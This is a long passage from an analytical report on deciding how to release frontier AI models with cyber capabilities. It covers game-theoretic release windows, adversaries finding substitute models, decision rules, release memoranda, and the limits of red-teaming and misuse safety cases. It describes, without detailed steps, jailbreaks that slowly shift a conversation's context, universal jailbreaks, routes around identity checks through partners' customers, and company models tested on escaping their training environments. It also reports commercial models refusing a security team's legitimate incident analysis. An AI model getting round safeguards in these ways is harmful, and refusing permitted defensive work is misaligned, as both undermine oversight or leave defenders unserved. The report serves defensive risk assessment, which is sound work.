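When both sides always have the same model, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare rises only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22, so the total loss falls by about 4%. In this game, giving everyone better models also leads to faster patches.

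The average waits help explain the extra attacks. With GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch after about 35 weeks and the adversary has an exploit after about 39. With Mythos Preview, the adversary finishes first by three weeks. On the researchers' own average rates, the adversary doesn't finish first with the two oldest models they studied, although they say in general terms that it does.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, it lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48. The lab loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 from the delay, which leaves a net gain of 2.28.

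The researchers also tested whether errors in the rates would change the choice. For each of the four steps between successive models, they drew 150 sets of rates at random around their estimates and solved the game again with one flaw. A defender-first release was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, and it did best for Mythos Preview.

### How much of the result comes from the set-up

In this game, a longer window can't hurt the defender, because its only effect on the race is to slow the adversary down. The only reason to choose a shorter one is the lab's cost of delay. The game can therefore estimate how much a head start helps defenders and whether that is worth the delay, but it can't test whether a head start helps at all.

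There is no public data on the cost of delay, so the researchers tried a range of values on an artificial example. They chose 0.05, which lies in a band where the best window was between zero and the maximum. The 80% to 95% result uses only this value. For Mythos Preview, they varied the cost, and a defender-first release stayed best across the range they tested, although its best length changed. Within the game, the preference for some window is therefore fairly secure, but the 24-week length is much less so.

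The researchers estimated the capability rates by giving benchmark results to five simulated experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and asking for weekly success rates. They did not observe people finding flaws or writing patches. All five experts ran on GPT-5.1, which was not one of the five models under study, so no model rated itself. But the random draws reflect only how much the five experts disagreed. If GPT-5.1 consistently overrates exploit-writing, all 150 draws contain roughly the same error.

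There is also only one adversary, and his only goal is damage. The researchers describe this as an upper bound on harm, because a real attacker would have costs and attack less. The bound holds for this one adversary, but it doesn't cover a second group attacking at the same time or a partner's employee who leaks access. Most importantly, the adversary can't switch from Opus 4.6 to another model during the 24 weeks, whatever other labs release.

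The number of flaws also matters a lot. With one flaw, the median window for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks, and with two flaws the best window is 24. The researchers stop at three flaws because the number of combinations grows so quickly, whereas the partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic opened its tiered programme to verified professionals 26 weeks after announcing Glasswing, but the closeness to 24 is probably a coincidence. The researchers say their game identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

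### When restriction delays defenders more

Unlike *The Oracle's Gambit*, Commey starts from the possibility that, while a developer restricts a model, capable adversaries and the defenders the developer didn't select both look for substitutes. A state agency can steal a model or buy access through an intermediary, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually can't. Restriction may then delay these defenders longer than the adversaries it is meant to stop.

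Commey gives each group a substitution rate. The illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for capable adversaries and 0.70 a year for defenders, so capable adversaries take an average of 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05 years, to find an adequate substitute, and defenders take about 1.43 years. The chance of finding a substitute is the same at every moment, so some actors find one in the first week and others take several years.

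To compare the two groups, he adds up the future time that each spends with access and counts later years for less. If *λ* is a group's substitution rate and *ρ* is the discount rate, the total is:

discounted access = *λ* ÷ (*ρ* × (*λ* + *ρ*))

With a discount rate of 0.05 a year, also chosen only for illustration, adversaries get 0.95 ÷ (0.05 × 1.00) = 19 discounted years, and defenders get 0.70 ÷ (0.05 × 0.75) = 18.67. By this arithmetic, restriction gives adversaries a third of a discounted year more access than defenders. Commey's baseline uses a higher discount rate, 0.35, which reduces the advantage to about 0.18 years. Adversaries are ahead at any positive discount rate as long as their substitution rate is higher.

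A third of a year doesn't prove that the developer should release the model. Commey also calculates how much capability an immediate release would add at a later date. After one year, the probability that a group would still have no substitute is *e*^(−*λ*). With his rates, this is 39% for capable adversaries and 50% for defenders, so release adds more to the defenders if the model is equally useful to both. Opportunistic misusers, however, have almost no access to substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full capability. Restriction works best against this group, which a comparison of only states and hospitals leaves out.

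Some evidence suggests that restriction can hinder defenders. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with frontier models from commercial providers. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Commey is cautious about generalising from this one incident, since nobody knows how often such refusals happen or how long a provider would take to lift one. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and also having a self-hosted model ready.

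Commey then compares his four policies under 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including misuse, the productivity of defenders and the harm from being unable to recall open weights. He repeats the comparison with wider input ranges. The table shows how often each policy gives the best result. The wide-range figure for defender-first release is 100% minus the figures for the other policies.

| Policy | Where it tends to win | Best in, original ranges | Best in, wider ranges |
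|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | Moderate misuse, especially if adversaries find substitutes quickly | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release, then open weights | Higher misuse, but wide access still valuable to defenders | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | Severe misuse and slow substitution | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with almost no safeguards | Very low misuse | 6.8% | 10.6% |

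These percentages show the share of Commey's chosen range in which each policy does best, not the probability that the policy is right. Controlled access rises from 18.3% to 32.3% just because he widened that range. Many of the results are also close, with near ties in 118 of the 642 combinations in which a defender-first release won.

The two models treat the same policy very differently. The adversary in *The Oracle's Gambit* chooses his attacks move by move but can't get another model. Commey's adversary can get another model, but he finds one at a fixed rate and does not look harder when the developer tightens access, a kind of response Commey leaves to future work. Neither model therefore fully includes displacement, although both use the term "adversary" for someone who is supposed to respond to the plan.

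### Whether defenders use the head start in time

A defender-first release gives defenders a real head start only if they deploy protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the window closes. Commey derives the chance of this from the rate *μ* at which the chosen defenders deploy protection, the adversary's substitution rate *λ*, and the window's length *τ* in years.

The chance that defenders deploy at around time *t* is proportional to *μe*^(−*μt*). The chance that the adversary still has no substitute at that time is *e*^(−*λt*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from time 0 to the end of the window gives:

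chance of a head start = *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The first part is the chance that the defenders beat the adversary if the window never closes. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

This example uses the 24-week window, which is 168 days or 0.46 years, and Commey's adversary rate of 0.95. It sets *μ* to 2, which means defenders take six months on average. This value is illustrative, and Commey's baseline is 2.5. The first part is 2 ÷ 2.95 = 68% and the second is 74%, so the chance of a head start is about 50%. With Commey's baseline, it would be 58%.

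The other half of the cases fail in one of two ways. In about 24% of all cases, the adversary finds a substitute first. In the remaining 26%, neither side has finished when the window closes. A longer window helps only with the second kind of failure, as the following arithmetic shows.

| Length of window | Defenders take 6 months on average | Defenders take 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 35% | 57% |
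| 168 days | 50% | 73% |
| 336 days | 63% | 80% |
| No limit | 68% | 81% |

Doubling the window from 168 to 336 days raises the chance from 50% to 63%. Halving the defenders' time raises it to 73% without making the public wait longer. On these figures, a developer with a fixed budget should probably pay people to write and test patches before it pays for another six months of exclusivity.

The adversary's rate is the least certain of the three. Commey cites an estimate from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If substitutes took four to seven months on average, the adversary's rate would be between 1.7 and 3 a year. For defenders who take six months, the chance of a head start in a 168-day window would fall to between 36% and 44%.

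That calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes the adversary could find a substitute on the first day. If the substitute arrives after exactly four months, defenders have a 49% chance of finishing first. If it arrives after exactly seven months, the window closes before then, and the chance is 60%. The distribution of the delay can therefore matter as much as its average. A published model may also be hard to use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators for running its open-weight model Kimi K3, and a state could obtain these more easily than a five-person criminal group could.

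All these figures describe one representative deployment. The selected defenders may look after only a small part of the exposed software, so a 50% chance doesn't mean that half of it becomes safe.

### Using the calculations in a review

The most useful output is often a break-even point. Rios and Rios Insua give the example of deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. Their figures for costs and success rates imply that the marshals are worthwhile if the chance of an attempted hijacking is above about 31%. Analysts who put that chance at 40% and 90% can therefore agree to use the marshals without settling their disagreement.

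Such calculations can also show that a long window may not protect people. Commey considers defenders who need two years on average and adversaries who find substitutes in three months. A one-year window then gives about an 11% chance of a head start, and even an endless window can't do better than one in nine. If a developer claims that a one-year window is bound to protect people because a year is long, but has no estimate of how fast defenders work, it has very little support for that claim.

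The inputs to the models have to come from elsewhere, and Commey lists six that nobody has measured, including the number of attackers whom only a public release would enable. A review could collect some of these. For example, the partners in a defender-first release could report when each patch reached users. Other inputs, such as how much weight to give a small chance of a catastrophe, are value judgements that data about patches can't settle.

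The best plan also depends on whose costs and benefits are counted. The lab in *The Oracle's Gambit* weighs the defender's welfare against its own cost of delay, so it may choose a shorter window than would be best for everyone. Commey points out that a lab can also choose too long a window, because controlled access brings in subscription revenue whether or not it improves security. Reviewers should run the calculation with and without the developer's costs to see whether the best plan depends on the developer's commercial interest.

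For Plans A and B, a reviewer can first assume that every actor finds his best response, then repeat the calculation with probabilities for what the actors know. If both methods favour the same plan, better estimates of the actors' knowledge probably won't change the choice. Here the methods disagree, and the choice depends on whether more than 61% of actors know that the partner route is easier. The developer can investigate this by checking whether sellers already advertise the partner's access and how many banned users appear in the partner's logs.

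## Turning the findings into a release decision

After the exercise, the reviewers have a list of responses that the developer couldn't counter in time. What to do about each one depends on what would have stopped the actor.

If a better safeguard would have stopped the actor, the developer can change the safeguard and keep the rest of the plan. For example, a physical security key would have kept out the criminal group with the stolen password. If the problem is a type of recipient, such as unvetted business customers, narrower access makes more sense. Staging or delaying a release helps only if somebody uses the extra time. Commey would therefore tie a defender-first release to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of the open-source software that other products depend on. If a response would do severe, irreversible harm under every plan, the remaining option is to withhold the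 system. The developer can release the system as planned if the actors' best remaining moves were already open to them without it.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute published through the standards agency NIST, also tells developers to consider modifying or delaying a release whose risk they can't manage, and suggests reassessing the risk after adding safeguards. In that reassessment, reviewers should play out more than the adversary response that prompted the new safeguards, because a group that can no longer use a stolen password will turn to its second choice, which the reviewers may not have played out yet.

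### Three rules for choosing a plan

Suppose three plans remain for a model that is good at finding software flaws. The reviewers estimate the harm from each class of actor over a year, in millions of dollars. The first figure in each cell is for the class's most likely response, and the second is for its most dangerous one. The figures are invented. Every class has a 20% chance of choosing the most dangerous response.

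| | Controlled access | Defender-first release | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 1 or 1 | 5 or 10 | 9 or 14 |
| Criminal groups | 2 or 7 | 3 or 13 | 5 or 10 |
| State unit | 4 or 34 | 3 or 13 | 2 or 7 |
| Expected total | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Worst-case total | 42 | 36 | 31 |

The figures include attacks that defenders fail to stop because they don't have the model. Leaving these attacks out would nearly always make withholding the model look like the best choice, because withholding it would seem to do no harm.

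Reviewers who want the least expected harm will choose controlled access, while those who want the least worst-case harm will choose public release. Others might set a limit of 8 on the expected harm from any one class. Controlled access exceeds that limit because the expected harm from the state unit is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 34 = 10, and public release exceeds it because the expected harm from casual misusers is also 10. Only the defender-first release stays within the limit, with expected harms of 6, 5 and 5.

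Expected harm suits frequent, moderate losses such as fraud, where good and bad luck tend to even out. But which option has the lowest expected harm depends on the 20% chance assigned to a dangerous response. Controlled access is lowest if that chance is below 40%, the defender-first release if it is between 40% and 50%, and public release if it is above 50%.

The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, so it is attractive when nobody can justify a probability estimate and the harm would be permanent. But it covers only the responses on the list, and a single far-fetched entry can determine the result. In this table it also assumes that all three classes choose their dangerous response in the same year. If they choose independently, the chance of that is 0.2³, or less than 1%.

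Limits make sense when less harm in one area shouldn't make up for more harm in another. A developer might reasonably refuse to accept more attacks on hospitals in exchange for less credit card fraud. If several plans stay within the limits, the reviewers can choose the one with the least expected harm. If none does, the developer has to improve a plan or delay the release.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the real one, and making it larger when the harm is more severe or less certain. A 25% margin lowers the limit from 8 to 6, and the defender-first release only just passes.

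The reviewers should write down the decision rule and any limits before they work through the adversaries' responses. Otherwise, someone who already prefers a plan can look for a rule that favours it.

### The release memorandum

Commey proposes that a developer record its decision in a release memorandum with five kinds of entry. The next table gives examples for the defender-first release. The chances of access without a release are based on his illustrative rates, and the other details are invented.

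| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | 12 months from the first defender's access |
| Actor classes | Casual misusers, criminal groups, a state unit, and defenders who were not selected, such as small hospitals |
| Access under restriction and release | State unit: 61% if the developer withholds the model, 95% if it releases it. Small hospitals: 50% and 80% |
| Evidence for each estimate | Partners' repair times: records of 200 flaws. Chance of a dangerous response: the judgement of two reviewers |
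| Conditions for reopening | Another developer publishes open weights that match the model on cyber tests |

The fourth entry covers what Commey calls conversion rates, or how quickly access turns into an attack or into working protection. It helps to mark every estimate as measured, played out or guessed, because a manager who sees only the totals would not know which estimates are guesses. Here the repair times are measured, but the 20% that determines which plan has the least expected harm is a guess.

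The memorandum should also state the decision rule, list the rejected plans with the reasons for rejecting them, and name any reviewer who disagreed. If the developer has to reopen the decision, a rejected plan may be the quickest replacement.

### Warning signs, deadlines and the person who must act

Commey lists four events that should each lead to a review before the next generation of models: new foreign open weights, a material fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed the safeguards, and failure to deploy promised protections. These are sensible choices, but "material" needs a number. He cites estimates by the UK AI Security Institute that one long simulated attack cost about $85 in model use with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for 11 attempts with Claude or 840 with DeepSeek. The estimates leave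 out labour and hardware, and the cheaper model may fail more often, so the threshold in the memorandum could be a cost per successful attempt.

Waiting for the next generation is also too slow for some of these events. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing the model, so a developer relying on the lack of a substitute would have had at most eleven days' notice.

Each warning sign needs a named person responsible for acting on it and a deadline. Suppose a criminal who gets in through a partner needs 14 days to start reselling access. The developer's weekly log may not arrive until 7 days after he gets in, the analyst takes 2 days to read it, and suspending the partner takes 3 days. That leaves 14 − 7 − 2 − 3 = 2 days to decide whether to suspend the partner.

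The named person needs the authority to suspend a paying partner, and needs a deputy to cover holidays. If neither decides within the two days, the suspension should start automatically. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from NIST workshop participants that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can react. For those attacks, the developer can approve an automatic limit in advance and let a person decide later whether to lift it.

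### What the developer can reverse

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of correction for a model whose developer still controls access. The developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict its capabilities or features, prohibit some uses, or shut it down.

The right correction depends on how the adversary responds. A limit on the number of answers would hinder a rival developer who needs millions to copy the model, but hardly affect a lone researcher who needs twenty. Banning accounts may stop the researcher but not a reseller.

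Corrections also affect legitimate customers, so the developer may hesitate to make them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on corrections in contracts beforehand and arranging fallbacks for customers who lose service. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour after reports of misuse but exempts pre-approved customers such as emergency services. The exemption makes a stolen login from one of these customers more valuable, because everyone else now has a limit. Reviewers should therefore analyze how adversaries would respond to the correction as well as to the release.

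O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests offering a model through a hosted service before publishing the weights. It also suggests keeping a channel for misuse reports and working with hosting platforms against versions altered for misuse. Removing an altered version from a popular site may at least keep casual misusers from finding it.

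The hosted period has to be long enough for the developer to learn something from it. An eleven-day period like Kimi K3's would produce only one weekly log. A 12-month horizon is also hard to justify for open weights, since people can keep them indefinitely and improve them. After the weights are released, reopening the decision can only change the next release or the help defenders receive.

### What official rules and guidance ask for

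NIST's guidance, the Illinois law, and the EU code each call for some of the work involved in adversary-response analysis, though none requires it by name.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guide dates from January 2025. Commey, whose release data run to 30 September 2026, still cites it as a second public draft. The guide asks developers to write threat profiles before training a model. Each profile covers the actor, the sequence of tasks the actor must complete, how the model would help with each task, and the resulting harm. The guide also asks developers to compare a red team's time and resources with those of a real actor and to consider the team's independence. None of its seven objectives is specifically about how actors will change their behaviour because of the release plan, although the margin of safety is partly meant to allow for what they learn after release.

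A newer federal document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), covers AI agents that take significant actions without instructions from their operator or an adversary. It therefore doesn't cover a criminal who tells a model to attack a company. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering adding a separate part on misuse when it updates its general guide to incident response.

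Illinois goes further on outside review with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

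The Senate version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to describe in their frameworks how they review risk assessments and the adequacy of mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model. Each year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check whether it has substantially complied. An audit could therefore confirm that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework did not address displacement. The signed law may differ in detail from the Senate version.

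The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of the misuse in a typical response matrix. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The espionage by GTG-1002 would probably not qualify, because its operators chose the targets and approved important steps.

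Parts of the EU AI Act require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risks, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should write risk scenarios and, with some exceptions, have independent outside evaluators test the models.

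### Keeping the record from helping misusers

A complete record is a ranked list of ways around the developer's safeguards, with estimates of how long each would go unnoticed. Publishing all of it would be reckless, but if the developer keeps all of it secret, outsiders can't tell a careful analysis from a poor one.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill contains a workable compromise for the documents it covers. Developers may redact what they publish to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets, but they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Auditors can see the unredacted documents, though the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

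In a release memorandum, the developer could usually publish the time horizon, the broad actor classes, the decision rule and the general conditions for reopening. It should withhold the success rate of each route, the delay before detection and the exact thresholds for warning signs. The developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. An auditor could then confirm that the developer hadn't rewritten its forecasts after an incident.

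Protecting trade secrets is the weakest reason for a redaction here, since a developer can easily call an embarrassing estimate commercially sensitive. The developer should label commercial redactions separately from security ones so that an auditor can challenge them.

### Questions for an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer with access to the full record can start with these questions:

- Did the developer choose the decision rule and limits before it saw the results?
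- Would another reasonable rule have selected a different plan? If so, why did the developer reject that rule?
- Which estimate would change the decision if it were wrong, and did anyone measure it?
- For each warning sign, do detection, decision and correction together take less time than the actor needs?
- Has the named person ever practised the correction, including on a weekend?
- Which losses would remain after the developer had used every correction available to it?
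- What did the analysis change? A plan can survive a review unaltered because it was good, but the record should then contain at least one serious response that the reviewers expected to succeed and the reason it failed.

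## How the method compares with red-teaming and safety case review

A developer about to release a powerful model has probably already had a red team attack it, and may have written a safety case too. Adversary-response analysis overlaps with red-teaming and safety case review but can't replace either.

| | Red-teaming | Safety case review | Adversary-response analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can testers make the system fail under these conditions? | Does the evidence support the claim that the system is safe enough in this setting? | What would each actor do about the plan, and could the developer counter it in time? |
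| Object tested | A system, with whichever safeguards are switched on | A written argument | The whole plan, including access rules, partners, timing and substitutes |
| Evidence produced | Working attacks, and records of the effort behind failed ones | Claims matched to evidence, with the gaps marked | Responses the developer can't counter, and break-even points |
| Typical blind spot | Routes and actors outside the testers' instructions | Anything the argument's authors left out | How well a safeguard really works, which the players can only guess |

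### What people mean by red-teaming

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes red-teaming as having experts from many fields spend time with a model to test its capabilities and break its safeguards. AISI lists it separately from human uplift evaluations, which compare what people can do with a model to what they can do with existing tools. Zhang cites one such trial, in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with ordinary internet search.

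Other organisations use the term "red-teaming" more loosely. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) complain that it covers several distinct exercises. Microsoft had 20 in-house specialists look for problems in GPT-4 and Bing, then brought in more than 50 for weekly rounds. OpenAI hired 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, at about $100 an hour. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, about 2,200 people had 50 minutes each to make models misbehave in up to 21 ways. Testers in such exercises look for anything that goes wrong, and usually don't have to imitate a particular opponent.

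In cybersecurity, red-teaming traditionally means that trained attackers spend weeks or months trying to break into an organisation's computer systems. The closest AI equivalent is what Ee and colleagues call adversary simulation, in which experts pursue a malicious goal with an AI system's help. The organisers can match the experts' skills and resources to those of a real actor. RAND, for example, had 14 teams of three researchers plan a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, others had only the internet, and eight specialists judged the plans. Ee and colleagues recommend including a control group, like the internet-only teams, because it shows what actors could do without the AI system. They would reserve adversary simulation for severe misuse because it costs a lot.

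Adversary simulation closely resembles playing out an adversary's response, but the players have less freedom. RAND's organisers had to assign each team its tools to make the comparison fair, so a team with only the internet couldn't go and find a model. Finding one is among the moves reviewers most want to see in adversary-response analysis.

Developers now also use "red-teaming" for tests in which the attacker is an AI. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape the isolated systems where it trains them. These tests are about what a model might do on its own, so a reviewer who reads that a developer "continuously red-teams" should check whether any of that work covers misuse by people.

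### Why failed attacks do not prove safety

One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because it shows only that these testers didn't succeed in the time they had. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety.

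Failed red-team attempts can be weak evidence of safety. If 300 independent attempts all fail, reviewers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1% (3 ÷ 300). But if misusers make 10,000 attempts of the same kind, a rate just under 1% would give them nearly 100 successes.

The problem gets worse if people can share what they find. Suppose one person in 1,000 is able to discover a general way around the safeguards. A red team of 50 people has a 95% chance of including no such person (0.999⁵⁰). A group of 10,000 users would include about ten, and only one of them has to publish the method. The red team could honestly report that it found no general way around the safeguards, and the developer would still learn very little about the month after release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* makes the same point without numbers, predicting that new methods of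 evasion will appear and more people will try them once a model is in use.

Test results also depend on the kind of attack testers use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper of 13 November 2026 in which Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model might refuse a blunt request but answer after a user has slowly changed the context over twenty messages, and testers who send 300 blunt requests would miss this.

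Evaluators have been fairly open about these limits. Zhang reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively but still couldn't confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. When AISI began testing models before release, techUK (2024), a British trade association, noted that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe".

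### Using the response matrix to choose tests

Ee and colleagues want developers to decide what to red-team by threat modelling, so that testers spend their time on the capabilities most likely to lead to serious harm. A response matrix can add the route, the actor and the deadline. Take the entry in which a criminal group buys access from one of the partner's customers because new accounts need an identity check. It translates into instructions for a red team fairly directly:

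- Reach the model as a customer of the partner, with the partner's filters.
- Use only the money and skills in the group's profile.
- Stop after a week, because the group would.
- Count the attack as a success only if it produces something the group could use before the developer reads the partner's logs.

Without the matrix, the testers would probably have used the developer's own service. The US digital rights organisation CDT (2024) warned in its comments on the U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guide that a developer's risk assessments and guardrails may not apply to downstream applications. It wanted red teams to work in realistic deployment environments.

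The actor's profile also helps determine how many tries a tester gets. Zhang asks whether success within five tries or within 100 better reflects an actor's time and money. If each try has an independent 3% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 14% in five tries and 95% in 100. A model that looks fairly safe against a group in a hurry could therefore look nearly useless as a barrier to a patient researcher.

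Some entries can't be turned into tests. For instance, nobody can red-team a rival's decision to publish a copied model, so reviewers have to rely on judgement or past cases instead.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Red-team results don't show how much misuse a release will cause, but a safety case can connect them to that question. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases first. A reviewer checks whether the evidence supports each claim in the safety case.

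*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer's AI assistant. The developer argues that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a limit. It can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, because the assistant would give dangerous help without safeguards. The safeguards include refusal training, identity checks, filters on requests and answers, account bans, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and daily fixes for any weaknesses found.

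Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered over time, which gives one effort curve per tester. Scores run from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for an answer as helpful as the unguarded model's.

Bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to work out how much time to add. Contractors receive a wage and a bonus for doing well, but own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might prefer the attacks to fail.

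The developer then has to judge whether that much effort would put people off. Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds:

uplift = yearly harm with the safeguarded assistant − yearly harm with no assistant

Each of the two harms is:

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

Experts estimate how long misusers would keep trying, and the average is taken over those times. The red team's results enter through an equation that shifts the success curve:

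*p*_post(*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r* ÷ *Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests fulfilled, *Q* is the number a misuser could use per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading safeguards to get them. The functions *p*_pre and *p*_post give the chance of success without and with safeguards. In other words, someone who gets *r* answers has the same chance either way, but the safeguards make him spend *E*(*r*) longer. He may give up before then. (The paper's formula for harm with no assistant contains *p*_pre, apparently by mistake, since the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

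Suppose, as an invented example, that misusers make 50 attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage. Half of them give up after one month and half after five, so they last three months on average. Each month of work adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success without an assistant and 0.2 points with an unguarded one. The safeguards force misusers to spend a month on evasion for every month of work, which halves the monthly gain from 0.2 points to 0.1.

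| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.15% | $7.5 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.6% | $30 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.3% | $15 million |

The safeguarded assistant adds $7.5 million of expected damage. If the limit is $5 million, the developer can't release it yet. Total damage would have to fall to $12.5 million, so the safeguards would have to slow misusers by a factor of 30 ÷ 12.5 = 2.4. That means adding 1.4 months of evasion to each month of a misuser's work. This gives the safeguards team a testable target, which a refusal rate doesn't.

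After release, the imaginary developer keeps the red team working, lets it search social media and black markets for new methods, and promises to correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. The correction could be a better filter or, in an extreme case, restricted access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but they test it by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer everything. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because misusers still need time to do the work, so a correction within one month comes early enough.

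### Where actors' responses put the argument under strain

One claim in the case is that the assistant can raise the risk above the limit only by helping novices along a single pathway to harm. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. If the harm is biological, neither of Zhang's two profiles fits that definition, because his graduate researcher knows microbiology and his criminal group has five members and up to $1 million. There may be a good reason to leave them out, such as evidence that the assistant would barely help them, and a reviewer who already has a list of actors will at least ask for that reason.

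Safeguards on one pathway can also send people to another. Suppose the experts left out a second pathway because 20 attempts a year on it produce only 80% of the permitted risk. If ten blocked novices switch to it and each makes one attempt a year, the 30 attempts will produce 120% of the permitted risk. The experts' assessment was correct for the number of people on that pathway before the release.

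Another claim is that individual testers are more competent on average than individual novices and have at least the same resources. This is easy to believe about writing prompts, since the developer hires contractors for that skill. Getting access through a partner takes different skills, such as deceiving a sales department. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by having a separate team attack the identity checks and asking experts to adjust for illegal methods that testers can't use. But the claim is about averages, and 50 testers who are all more competent than the average novice can still miss a method that one user in 10,000 finds.

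Clymer and colleagues expect the pool of people probing the safeguards to grow after release. They point out that someone with no harmful intentions may find a jailbreak and share it, which is why their red team never stops. In their simulation, however, a published jailbreak doesn't change the number or spacing of attempts. That seems doubtful, because an easy method should attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If the extra risk built up steadily and in proportion to the number of attempts, three times as many attempts would shorten the three months to one, leaving the developer no time to spare. The real effect would probably be smaller because newcomers need time to get started, but a reviewer can check by rerunning the simulation with more attempts.

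Fast attacks are a more serious difficulty. The case counts something as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks, and the uplift model assumes that nobody succeeds faster. The model therefore excludes a criminal group that buys a stolen login and collects its money within a week. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time to prevent such fast harms, and they leave the problem open.

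### The reply that a good safety case already does this

A defender of safety cases could fairly object that these criticisms all concern one example. A good case already includes threat modelling, and the one by Clymer and colleagues forecasts risk a month ahead and simulates a sudden failure. AISI also says that a full safety case would include sociotechnical arguments, for example about whether staff have the right training. A section on partners and substitutes could be added too.

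This reply is right that a safety case could include an analysis of actors' responses as evidence, and that may be the best place for it. But the example case gets its numbers by holding much of the actors' behaviour fixed. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, and that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false and say that all of them can be made conservative, meaning that any error exaggerates the risk.

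A safety case could treat displacement conservatively by assuming that every adversary uses the easiest route. This is the best-response calculation from game theory, and it has the same drawback here. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which are too conservative may "cry wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily. A more realistic assumption would require estimating who would move and how fast, which is adversary-response analysis inside the safety case.

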